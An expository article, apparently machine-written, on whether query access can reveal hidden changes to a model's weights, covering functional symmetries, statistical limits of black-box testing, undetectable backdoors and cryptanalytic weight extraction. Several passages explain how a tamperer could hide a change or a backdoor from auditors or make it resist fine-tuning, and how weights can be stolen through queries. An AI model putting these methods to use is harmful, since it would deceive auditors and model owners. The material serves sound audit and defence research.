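# Detecting Hidden Changes to an AI Model's Weights from Its Outputs Alone

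## What queries can show about a model's weights

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. Training sets the weights, which together with the network's architecture determine its output for each input. Companies that run large AI models rarely release the weights, and most people use a model through an interface that takes their input and returns an answer. If somebody alters the weights, the answers are the users' only evidence of the change.

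Changes to a model's weights are common, usually for mundane reasons. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes providers who quantize a model (store its weights at lower precision to save money) or fine-tune it (train it a little further), possibly without telling anyone. A change can also be malicious. An insider or supplier can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only on inputs with a particular feature. Ordinary use is a poor way to detect either kind of change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that bugs in 2025 degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Those bugs were in the serving infrastructure, not the weights, so changed answers alone don't show that the weights have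 changed.

### The function and the weights behind it

A network with the list of weights θ computes the function f_θ. If somebody replaces θ with θ′, an outsider with query access can choose inputs x₁, x₂, … and record the answers, but can't see either list of weights or anything that happens inside the network. In Chauvin and colleagues' version of the problem, a tester queries the network when its weights are θ₀ and again later when they are θ₁, and has to decide whether θ₀ = θ₁.

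Strictly speaking, queries cannot confirm that a model's weights are unchanged, because its answers depend on the weights only through the function they compute. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, describe a map that sends each setting of the weights to its function. In many architectures, different settings compute the same function, for example when the units in a layer are reordered along with their connections. All the settings that share a function make up its fibre. Any two settings θ and θ′ in a fibre are functionally equivalent, meaning that f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every input x, so no query can distinguish them. The weights are identifiable up to a given list of harmless changes if those changes can turn any setting in a fibre into any other. The function then determines the weights except for those known changes.

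If two models compute different functions, their weights must differ. But different sets of weights can compute the same function, so even agreement on every input would not show which set is running.

### Kinds of answer

How much a query tells depends on what comes back. A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text, and computes a raw score z_i, the logit, for each token i that could come next. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

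P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more random when it is high and more predictable when it is low. The system then draws the next token from these probabilities. A log-probability is the logarithm of P(i) at T = 1. Suppose that after some prompt only three tokens are possible, and that a change of weights shifts their probabilities like this:

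| Next token | Original probability | Original log-probability | Altered probability | Altered log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| C | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.20 | −1.61 |

An interface that returned full logits would expose this change in one answer. Some interfaces return the k highest log-probabilities along with the chosen token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. The highest one alone would reveal this change, since it moves from −0.51 to −0.69. In practice, identical requests give slightly different log-probabilities, because other users' requests share the same batch and because successive requests may run on different hardware.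 When the same researchers sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 over two weeks, each token's log-probability fluctuated around an average, so a tester has to compare averages rather than look for any mismatch.

Most interfaces return only sampled tokens. A single token gives little information about the model's probabilities, but a tester can estimate them by repeating the same query many times. The estimate improves slowly. After 10,000 draws, the standard error for the probability of A is about half a percentage point.

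The least informative output is the hard label, which gives only the top token or class. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, define it as the index of the largest logit, with ties going to the lowest index. In the table, the hard label is A both before and after the change, so repeating the prompt a million times would show nothing. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, compare the raw output to the complete ciphertext in code-breaking and say that every other kind of output reveals only some property of it. But the tester can choose a prompt on which two tokens are almost tied for first place, where a tiny change of weights can flip the label. A hard label from such a prompt can reveal more than a richer output from a carelessly chosen one.

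Whether two networks count as equivalent also depends on the kind of answer the interface returns. Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by the same positive constant changes none of its hard labels, so the original and scaled networks are indistinguishable through an interface that returns only labels, but easy to tell apart through one that returns logits. Because hard labels don't reveal this scaling, Chen and colleagues (2024) count an attack as successful if it produces a network whose raw output is a fixed positive multiple of the original's.

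### Three different tasks

Recovering the weights, comparing them with a reference, and looking for planted behaviour without a reference are separate problems, and a result on one often provides little information about the others.

Attempts to recover a model through queries aim at a usable copy. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) dismiss exact recovery as a goal for many kinds of network, because queries can at best identify the class of equivalent networks that the target belongs to. The hardest goal that still makes sense is functionally equivalent extraction, which produces a copy that agrees with the target on every input. In practice, success usually means that the copy's outputs are within a small tolerance of the target's on all but a small fraction of inputs. That standard is good enough for stealing a model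 but weaker for detecting a hidden change, which may affect only the inputs in that fraction.

The tester compares the endpoint (the address at which a provider serves a model) with a reference, which is either a trusted copy of the weights run locally or answers saved from an earlier date. Gao and colleagues treat this as a two-sample problem. The tester draws prompts from a fixed distribution, collects completions from the reference (distribution P) and the endpoint (distribution Q), and tests whether P = Q. A single reproducible difference is enough to show that they differ, and the tester doesn't need to learn any of the weights. Proving that two models behave identically is much harder. Jagielski and colleagues show that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard even with access to both sets of weights, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer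 scientists doubt that one exists.

Without a reference, a tester needs a standard for what an honest model would look like in order to judge whether something was planted. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses an honest training procedure as the standard. The tester receives one model and has to guess whether it came from that procedure or from a tampered version of it. Training involves random choices, so honest runs produce different models, and a mismatch with one particular honest model would not prove tampering.

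### False alarms, misses and total variation distance

A test takes the recorded answers and reports "changed" or "unchanged". Its false-alarm rate is the probability that it reports a change when there is none, and its miss rate is the probability that it reports no change when there is one. Neither rate is enough to judge a test on its own, since a test that never reports a change has a false-alarm rate of zero but misses every change. In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues therefore judge a test by the sum of the two rates. Gao and colleagues fix the false-alarm rate, at 5% in their experiments, and look for the test with the fewest misses. A 5% rate is reasonable for a one-off audit but far too high for continuous monitoring, since an hourly test would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed.

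A test that ignores the answers and reports a change with some probability a has a false-alarm rate of a and a miss rate of 1 − a, so its sum is exactly 1. How far below 1 can any test get? That depends on one quantity, the total variation distance between the distribution of answers before the change, P, and after it, Q. It is the largest difference in probability that P and Q assign to the same event, and for a finite list of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences. For the table above:

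TV(P, Q) = ½ (|0.60 − 0.50| + |0.30 − 0.30| + |0.10 − 0.20|) = 0.10

If the tester sees one sampled token, any fixed rule amounts to a set R of tokens that trigger the alarm. Its false-alarm rate is P(R) and its miss rate is 1 − Q(R), so their sum is 1 − (Q(R) − P(R)), which cannot be smaller than 1 − TV(P, Q) = 0.90. Raising the alarm on C reaches this minimum (0.10 + 0.80), as does raising it on B or C (0.40 + 0.50). Raising it on A gives 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, which is worse than guessing. Randomising between rules cannot bring the sum below 0.90 either.

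The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive this limit from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result on the best test between two hypotheses. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves an equivalent result, that if the original and altered models are equally likely beforehand, the best test is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. In the example, this error rate is 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

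More samples help, but Srivastava also shows that after m independent draws the sum of the two error rates is still at least (1 − TV)^m. With TV = 0.10, this floor is 0.35 after ten draws, and getting the sum below 0.05 takes at least 29. A normal approximation suggests that these two distributions would need about 170 draws, even for a tester who knows both exactly. According to *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026), telling whether two unknown distributions over k outcomes are the same or far apart takes, in the worst case, on the order of k^(2/3) samples. For the Llama 3 models, which have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that would be roughly 2,500 samples for a single prompt, up to a constant factor. Real language models are easier to test than the worst case because they usually put nearly all the probability on a few tokens.

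If P and Q describe the whole record of questions and answers, the bound also holds for both passive testers, who draw inputs from a fixed distribution, and adaptive testers, who choose each input after seeing the earlier answers. If the altered model behaves like the original on every input the tester would ever send, the distance between P and Q is zero and the sum of the error rates cannot fall below 1.

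### Information that is absent and information out of reach

Total variation distance does not account for computing time. A large distance guarantees that a good test exists, but that test may take too long to run. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) therefore distinguishes statistical from computational undetectability. A change is statistically undetectable if the two distributions are so close that no procedure can reliably tell them apart, however long it runs. It is computationally undetectable if no efficient procedure can, even though the distributions may be far apart. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The definition that Goldwasser and colleagues use requires an efficient distinguisher's advantage over guessing to shrink faster than one over any polynomial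 in a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the secret key.

A classifier can be backdoored so that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can feasibly find an input on which it and the original model disagree. Such inputs exist, and a tester with unlimited time would find one by trying every input.

Querying every possible input can be infeasible even for small networks that use no cryptography. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that give a non-zero output on at most a p^(−k) share of inputs, where p is the number of values each input feature can take. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 8, a network 24 units wide may need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ queries in the worst case. At a million queries a second, that would take more than half a million years.

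Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger, statistical guarantee for networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix. Even a tester who can read every weight cannot tell whether such a network came from honest or tampered training. The guarantee does not extend to detecting substituted weights, because a tester who also had a trusted copy of the intended weights would notice the change at once.

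Limits on computing power apply to both the attacker and the defender, and they can help or hinder the defender. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies a formal game in which the attacker's method has to work for a randomly chosen trigger, the feature of an input that sets off the planted behaviour. Without computational limits, defence is exactly as hard as learning the class of functions in question. With them, defence is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes rich enough to support obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. A computational barrier can in principle fall if somebody breaks the assumption it rests on or leaks the key. To overcome a statistical barrier, the tester needs different questions, more answers or another kind of access, because more computing power does not help.

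What an outsider can learn about a hidden change depends on four things. The first is whether the change alters any output at all. The second is how many inputs it affects. If it affects nearly all of them, a handful of ordinary prompts will reveal it, but it may affect only one in a billion. The third is whether anyone can find the affected inputs with the time and queries available. The fourth is whether the answers come from the weights in question or from something else the provider is serving at the same address.

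## Weight changes that leave every output the same

A very small network is enough to show how weights can change while every answer stays the same. Many networks use a unit called ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Take a network with one input x and two such units, or neurons:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(3 − x)

The left neuron has an incoming weight of 1, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 2. The right neuron's values are −1, 3 and −1, in the same order. Swapping the neurons changes the list of weights from (1, −1, 2, −1, 3, −1) to (−1, 3, −1, 1, −1, 2). The output is the sum of the neurons' contributions, so their order doesn't affect it. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders, all of which compute the same function.

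Now multiply the left neuron's incoming weight and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10. It becomes 0.2·ReLU(10x − 10), and the outputs still agree:

| x | 2·ReLU(x − 1) | 0.2·ReLU(10x − 10) | −ReLU(3 − x) | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | 0 | 8 |

This rescaling works for any positive factor c, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z). It fails for negative factors, which would switch the neuron on where it used to be off. Rescaling or reordering can change the last digit of an answer through rounding, the same kind of noise that makes identical requests return slightly different log-probabilities.

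Some weights have no effect on the output. Suppose x is the brightness of a pixel, which is never negative, and add a third neuron, 7·ReLU(−5x − 2). The quantity in brackets is never above −2, so the neuron always outputs zero. Its outgoing weight could therefore be any number, and its incoming weight and bias could be any two negative numbers. In deeper layers, this works without any assumption about the model's input, because a ReLU layer passes only non-negative numbers to the next layer.

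Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, use the term hidden symmetry for any freedom beyond reordering and positive rescaling. Silent neurons are one source of it. Another is a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers that are never active together, so the weight between them has no effect. In ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x − 3)), for example, w can be any number up to 1 without changing the output, because the neuron it multiplies is off below x = 3 and the outer neuron is off above x = 3. A later layer can also flatten structure that earlier layers built, so the weights that produced that structure no longer affect the output. The outputs of a layer may also all lie in a space with fewer dimensions than the layer has neurons. If two neurons always give the same output, the next layer can weight them 1 and 1, or 1,001 and −999, with the same result.

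### How far the function determines the weights

For networks that use tanh, an older and smoother alternative to ReLU, mathematicians answered this question in the 1990s. Tanh doesn't allow rescaling, but tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together leaves every output the same. Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that sign flips and reorderings are the only such changes in a tanh network with one hidden layer, provided that no neuron is superfluous, meaning that none has a zero outgoing weight or a constant output and no two are equal up to sign. Charles Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks in 1994, under conditions that almost all weights meet, such as that no weight is zero and no two biases in a layer have the same magnitude. According to Zhao and colleagues, two tanh networks that meet such conditions and compute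 the same function must also have the same architecture. Under these conditions, a layer of n tanh neurons has exactly n!·2ⁿ equivalent versions, which is 8 for two neurons.

The weights of ReLU networks are harder to determine from their outputs, because a neuron has no effect on the function wherever it is off. It does create a crease in the graph at the point where it switches on. The graph of f consists of straight pieces with slopes 1, 3 and 2, which meet at x = 1 and x = 3. The location of the crease at x = 1 gives the ratio of the left neuron's bias to its incoming weight, and the change in slope there, from 1 to 3, gives the product of its incoming and outgoing weights. Rescaling the neuron's weights and bias changes neither this ratio nor this product.

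A crease does not show on which side the neuron is active. Usually the slopes of the outer pieces settle that, but not always. These two networks agree for every x:

ReLU(x − 1) + ReLU(3 − x) = ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x − 3) + 2

Both give 3 at x = 0, 2 at x = 2, and 4 at x = 5. Each neuron is now active on the opposite side of its threshold, and an output bias of 2 makes up the difference. This works because the products of incoming and outgoing weights on the left, 1 and −1, add up to zero. In f the products are 2 and 1, so the same flip would change the function.

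With more inputs and layers, the creases become lines or surfaces that bend where they cross the creases of earlier layers. In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry to work out when the creases reveal the weights. Grigsby and colleagues state the conditions as follows: every crease must be visible in the final function, the creases of any two neurons in neighbouring layers must cross somewhere, and they must cross in a regular way, with no other creases passing through the same intersection. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, interpret this result more narrowly than earlier researchers did. On their reading, it applies only to comparisons between weight settings that all meet the conditions, and the side of its crease on which each neuron in the last hidden layer is active remains undetermined, as in the example above.

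Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved, also in 2020, that if no layer is wider than the one before it, some region of weight settings has no hidden symmetries. Grigsby and colleagues proved the same for networks in which every layer is at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar then covered almost every architecture by proving that, whenever the input and all hidden layers have a width of at least two, there is a non-empty open set of weights that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. (A set is open if every small enough change to a member stays inside it, so a non-empty open set has positive volume.) The maximum number of independent ways to vary the function is therefore the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling removes one degree of freedom per hidden neuron. For example, a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons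 and one output has nine weights and biases, so its function can vary in at most seven independent ways.

A region of positive volume can still be a small part of the whole. To estimate how common hidden symmetries are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random weight settings for each of several architectures and counted the independent ways in which tiny weight changes could alter the output. These are the shares of networks that reached the maximum, with the input as wide as the hidden layers:

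| Depth | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 66% |
| 6 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

The true shares may be somewhat higher, because a finite sample of inputs can miss an effect that appears only in a small region. The networks are also tiny and untrained, but the drop from depth 4 to depth 6 suggests that hidden symmetries are normal in deep, narrow networks. The proof that some weights have no hidden symmetries is therefore little help in checking a particular network.

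Even a network with no superfluous neurons can have weights that change without affecting its function. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of networks that have no smaller equivalent within their architecture but whose weights can be changed continuously in this way. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that checking a network a few layers at a time can miss this possibility. In some networks, the function of each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, but the function of the whole network does not determine the network's weights.

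For three-layer networks with a bottleneck, Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the equivalent settings of generic weights, meaning weights that avoid a list of special coincidences. This leads to a polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether two sets of weights compute the same function. The result is consistent with the proof that this problem is NP-hard, because that proof concerns the worst case over all networks. The algorithm needs both sets of weights, so an inspector with access to the files can use it, but somebody who can only send queries cannot.

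### Exceptions that somebody can choose

A theorem about almost all weights allows exceptions in a set of zero volume. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution avoid that set with probability 1, so mathematicians usually ignore it. The weights in the set satisfy exact equations, such as a weight being zero, two neurons being identical or two products cancelling. Someone who tampers with a model can choose weights that satisfy such an equation instead of drawing them at random.

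According to Grillo and Montúfar, Phuong and Lampert's result covers only comparisons between generic settings of the weights. It doesn't rule out that a generic network has an equivalent with specially chosen weights, which someone hiding a change might look for. Grillo and Montúfar's own theorem does rule this out when the original weights lie in their open set. In that case, the only invisible changes within the same architecture are reorderings and rescalings.

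An attacker could get around this strong guarantee by setting the outgoing weights of a nearly useless neuron to zero, which makes one very small change to the outputs. The neuron's incoming weights can then take any values without affecting the outputs further. The attacker could also replace the network with a larger one that has spare neurons, since an outsider who sees only the outputs can't count its neurons.

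The theorems also assume that a tester can feed in any list of real numbers and read the exact output. People who use a language model can send only tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the first layer can receive only finitely many different vectors at each position. Two sets of weights may therefore produce different outputs for other vectors but the same outputs for every prompt that a user can type.

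### Moving a matrix through an attention layer

Language models are mostly transformers, whose central component is attention. An attention layer looks at a sequence of token vectors and replaces each with a weighted average of information from the others. It does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Write x_m for the vector of token m, a row of d numbers. Each head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, both of size d × d_h, and scores the relevance of token n to token m as

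s_mn = (x_m W_Q)(x_n W_K)ᵀ = x_m W_Q W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

The attention scores depend on W_Q and W_K only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. For any invertible d_h × d_h matrix A, replacing W_Q with W_Q A and W_K with W_K (A⁻¹)ᵀ leaves every score the same, because the new product, W_Q A A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, equals the old one. If d_h were 1, A would be a single nonzero number, and choosing A = 2 would double the query weights and halve the key weights.

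The head then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, averages the vectors x_n W_V with those weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Only the product W_V W_O matters in this step, so we can replace W_V with W_V B and W_O with B⁻¹ W_O, where B is a second invertible matrix, without changing the output. With d_h = 128, A and B each contain 16,384 freely chosen numbers for every head in every layer. Reordering the heads within a layer, along with their matrices, also leaves the output the same.

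Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, proved that a single attention layer has no other symmetries if d_h is at most d, the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O have the highest rank their sizes allow, and no two heads share the same product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Random weights meet these conditions, but again somebody can choose weights that don't. If two heads have the same W_Q W_Kᵀ, they compute identical averages, and only the sum of their products W_V W_O affects the output. Somebody could then move part of one head's contribution to the other without changing the output.

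Many current models use rotary position encoding, which encodes the distance between two tokens by rotating their query and key vectors. The score becomes x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ, where the rotation matrix R depends on the distance m − n. The replacement above turns the middle part into W_Q A R A⁻¹ W_Kᵀ, and A cancels only if AR = RA for every distance. R rotates the coordinates in pairs, with a different angle for each pair, so A can only rotate and rescale within each pair. That takes two numbers per pair, or d_h in all. For d_h = 128, the freedom between queries and keys falls from 16,384 numbers per head to 128. The freedom between values and outputs is unaffected. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that no other freedom remains, under similar conditions on rank and on differences between heads.

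Both theorems are about a single layer whose inputs and outputs are fully visible. In a complete model, the connections between layers allow further weight changes that leave the outputs the same. Theus and colleagues found in 2025 that all the vectors passed between layers can be multiplied by one orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), as long as every matrix that reads or writes those vectors is adjusted to match. Tran and colleagues explained in 2026 that this holds exactly in models with RMSNorm, a step that divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, because rotation and reflection don't change that size. For vectors of length 4,096, such a matrix has about 8.4 million free parameters, and applying it would change nearly every weight matrix in the model. Tran and colleagues also reported that nobody had yet given a complete list of symmetries across the layers of a deep model.

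Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, gives such a list for a simplified model, a stack of single-head attention layers with no causal mask (the rule that stops a token from looking ahead) and no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output). For nearly all weights, the function determines the product of all the value matrices and each layer's score matrix, expressed in terms of the original input. This holds if the combined value matrix isn't zero and no score matrix before the last layer is skew-symmetric, meaning equal to minus its own transpose. The zero matrix, for example, is skew-symmetric, and a layer with zero scores replaces every token with the same plain average. Later layers then average identical vectors, so their score matrices can take any values without changing the output. With two tokens, every skew-symmetric score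 matrix makes the layer's output vectors identical.

Even when the function determines the weights, a weight change can have too small an effect on the outputs to measure. Konda multiplies all the query and key matrices by a small number t and calculates how strongly the outputs respond to further small changes. For ordinary softmax attention, the response to changes in the first layer's queries and keys shrinks in proportion to t, in the second layer to t⁵, and in the third to t¹⁷. With t = 0.1, the third layer's effect is on the order of 10⁻¹⁷, below the rounding error of double-precision arithmetic. In one three-layer experiment, the outputs depended on 52 independent directions in weight space, but a standard double-precision calculation found only 40, and the other twelve looked just like true symmetries. A tester who sees no change in the output therefore can't tell whether the weights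 moved along a symmetry or in a direction that barely affects the output.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real language models, which have many heads, causal masks and skip connections. Skip connections should help the tester, because they keep a layer from erasing the differences between tokens. Konda leaves these architectures and deep stacks with several exceptional layers to future work, and has no data on how often trained networks come close to such a collapse.

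### Poorer answers hide more changes

All the changes so far leave even the raw logits alone. If the interface returns less than that, more changes become invisible. Take three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0:

| Change | Logits | Probabilities | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | First token |
| Add 100 to each | 102, 101, 100 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | First token |
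| Multiply each by 10 | 20, 10, 0 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 | First token |

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax formula by exp(c/T), which cancels. Adding the same vector g to every row of the final weight matrix has this effect, because it changes every logit by g·h, where h is the last hidden vector. This amount varies between prompts but is the same for every candidate next token, so log-probabilities never show it. In a model whose hidden vectors have length 4,096, this gives 4,096 more numbers that can be chosen freely.

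The rescaling in the last row changes log-probabilities but not hard labels. Sampled tokens reveal it if the tester knows the temperature, but a provider who multiplied both the logits and the temperature by 10 would leave every sampling probability unchanged. Hard labels also hide changes that aren't neat symmetries, as long as the top token stays the same.

### Why an invisible change can still matter

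A weight change that leaves every output the same can still matter if someone later modifies the model. Owners usually do modify their models, by fine-tuning them, quantizing them or sometimes averaging their weights with those of other models. These operations act directly on the weights, so they can produce different results from two networks that had identical outputs.

f and its rescaled version both output 1 at x = 2, but a single step of gradient descent towards a higher output at that point, with a step size of 0.01, makes their outputs differ. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. In the original, the left neuron's incoming weight goes from 1 to 1.04, its bias from −1 to −0.98 and its outgoing weight from 2 to 2.01. In the rescaled version, the outgoing weight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, because it multiplies a number ten times as large, while the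 other two barely move. With the right neuron's update included, the output at x = 2 becomes 1.27 in the original and 2.06 in the rescaled version. At x = 5, where both gave 8 before the step, the original gives 8.48 and the rescaled version 12.01.

More training doesn't make the rescaled version's weights match the original's again. If the steps are very small, training keeps one quantity constant for every ReLU neuron: the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. For the left neuron, this is 1 + 1 − 4 = −2 in the original and 100 + 100 − 0.04 = 199.96 in the rescaled version. Gegenfurtner and colleagues found that some, but not all, hidden symmetries also have conserved quantities like this.

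Quantization can also make equivalent networks produce different outputs. Suppose a scheme rounds the incoming weights of a layer to whole multiples, from −7 to 7, of a step equal to one seventh of the largest weight. Rounding leaves the original incoming weights, 1 and −1, unchanged. In the rescaled network they are 10 and −1, so the step is 1.43 and the −1 becomes −1.43. The output at x = 2 is then 1.86 instead of 1, and the error comes from the right neuron, whose weights the rescaling had not changed. A scheme with a separate step for each neuron avoids this error, but the outgoing weights 0.2 and −1 would still share a step, and the 0.2 would become 0.14.

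Swapping f's two neurons leaves its outputs unchanged, but averaging the weights of the original and swapped versions gives both neurons an incoming weight of 0, a bias of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.5. The averaged network outputs 1 for every x.

An attacker could use such differences to control how a model responds when its next owner trains it. In the extreme case, a theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that every network that outputs 0 or 1 has an equivalent that gradient descent cannot change. The construction puts three copies of the network side by side and adds a final unit that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight in the copies affects at most one of them, and the other two outvote it. The three votes add up to either 0 or 3, so the final unit's threshold, which starts at 1.5, can also move anywhere between those values without changing the output. A small change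 to any single weight therefore leaves the output the same, so the gradient is zero for any training data and any measure of error, and gradient descent leaves the weights where they started.

The new network, which takes a majority vote of three copies of the old one, is about three times as large and one layer deeper, so changing the weights of a fixed architecture can't produce it. It also relies on yes-or-no outputs, and majority voting doesn't carry over directly to a language model's logits, which vary continuously. The argument covers only training that follows the gradient. A method that tried random changes to many weights at once could alter two copies together and change the vote. Goldwasser and colleagues care about the result because a buyer might hope to remove a backdoor with a little extra training. Their own backdoor, which checks inputs for a digital signature, tends to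 resist this even without the three copies, because the weights that check the signature are inactive on every input the buyer can produce.

If training cannot change a network, anyone who tries to train it will easily notice, because the error never goes down. Training can also reveal the milder cases. Some providers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights. A tester with a trusted copy could run the same training on both and compare their answers afterwards, if they know the provider's training procedure well enough to repeat it. In the example above, one training step is enough to distinguish two networks that give the same answer to every ordinary query.

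## Recovering a network's weights from its answers

An outsider who could recover all of a model's weights could detect changes without statistical tests, by putting the recovered weights and the reference's weights into the same standard form and comparing them number by number. For ReLU networks, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) uses a form that scales each hidden neuron's incoming weights to length 1 as a vector and adjusts its bias and outgoing weights to keep the function the same. Listing each layer's neurons in a fixed order removes differences that come only from their ordering. If the network has no hidden symmetries, any remaining difference larger than the recovery error means that the function has changed. Complete agreement means that the function is the same on every input, however rare.

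Most of this research is about stealing a model's weights. Researchers call this cryptanalytic extraction because they treat the weights like the secret key of a cipher.

### One neuron, step by step

Suppose the network behind the interface is

f(x, y) = 2·ReLU(3x − 4y − 5) + 1

and the tester knows only that it has two inputs and one ReLU neuron. They start by looking for a switching point, an input at which the neuron is just about to turn on. With y fixed at 0, the outputs at x = 0, 1, 3 and 4 are 1, 1, 9 and 15. The slope is 0 on the left and 6 on the right, and the two straight lines meet at x = 5/3. So p = (5/3, 0) is a switching point.

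Next the tester takes a small step h = 0.1 from p, forwards and backwards, in several directions Δ, and computes the change in slope, (f(p + hΔ) + f(p − hΔ) − 2f(p)) / h:

| Direction Δ | f(p + hΔ) | f(p − hΔ) | Change in slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.6 | 1 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1.8 | 8 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |

Anything linear at p cancels out of this formula, so only the switching neuron contributes. The first two rows give the relative sizes of its incoming weights, 6 to 8. The third row would be 6 + 8 = 14 if the weights had the same sign, but it is 2, so the signs are opposite. Scaled to length 1, the incoming weights are either (0.6, −0.8) or (−0.6, 0.8). The neuron's input is zero at p, so the bias is −1 in the first case and 1 in the second.

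The output rises in the direction (0.6, −0.8) and stays flat in the opposite one, so the first case is right. Moving one unit in that direction adds 10 to the output, so the outgoing weight is 10. Dividing the original weights 3, −4 and −5 by 5 and multiplying the original outgoing weight, 2, by 5 gives exactly the recovered values. If somebody had raised the outgoing weight from 2 to 2.1, the tester would get 10.5 instead of 10.

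### Signs and deeper layers

In a larger network, other neurons give the output a slope on both sides of the crease, so the sign is harder to determine. When a layer is no wider than its input, the tester can look for an input change that affects only the target neuron's value. If the output doesn't change, the neuron is off on that side of the crease. For wider layers, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, who introduced the slope method in 2020, had to try combinations of signs, and n neurons have 2ⁿ of them. In 2024 Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a faster method, the neuron wiggle, which uses a small step that changes the target neuron's value as much as possible and the values of the other neurons in a layer of d only about 1/√d as much. On the inactive side, the ReLU blocks the largest part of this change, so the output usually changes less. Because there are exceptions, the tester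 takes a vote over many switching points. A single wrong sign typically ruins the recovery of the next layer.

Once the tester knows a layer, they can compute its output for any input and treat the next layer like the first. But a switching point doesn't reveal the weights attached to neurons of the known layer that are off there. One switching point might give (a, b, 0, d, 0), and another a multiple of (a, b, 0, 0, e). The matching ratio of a to b suggests that both belong to the same neuron, with weights (a, b, 0, d, e).

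*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains why this procedure kept failing after about three layers. If an earlier layer has only a few active neurons, the equations for a later neuron have many solutions. In the fourth layer of one test network, only about 6% of switching points gave a unique answer. Switching points from deeper layers can also combine into a convincing but false neuron in the target layer. Liu and colleagues intersected the solution sets of pairs of points, which made at least 90% of the points usable. To remove false neurons, they looked for creases that bend where no known neuron could have bent them, since these must belong to a deeper layer.

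### What researchers have recovered

Work on the problem goes back to a 1991 paper by Eric Baum. A 2020 attack recovered a digit-recognition network with 100,000 parameters in about 3 million queries and less than an hour, but it worked only on shallow networks. Canales-Martínez and colleagues reported success on a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, about 1.2 million parameters, but assumed that the attacker already knew the weights up to sign. Foerster and colleagues then tried to recover the fourth layer of a much narrower network and had recovered 6 of the layer's 16 neurons after 36 hours.

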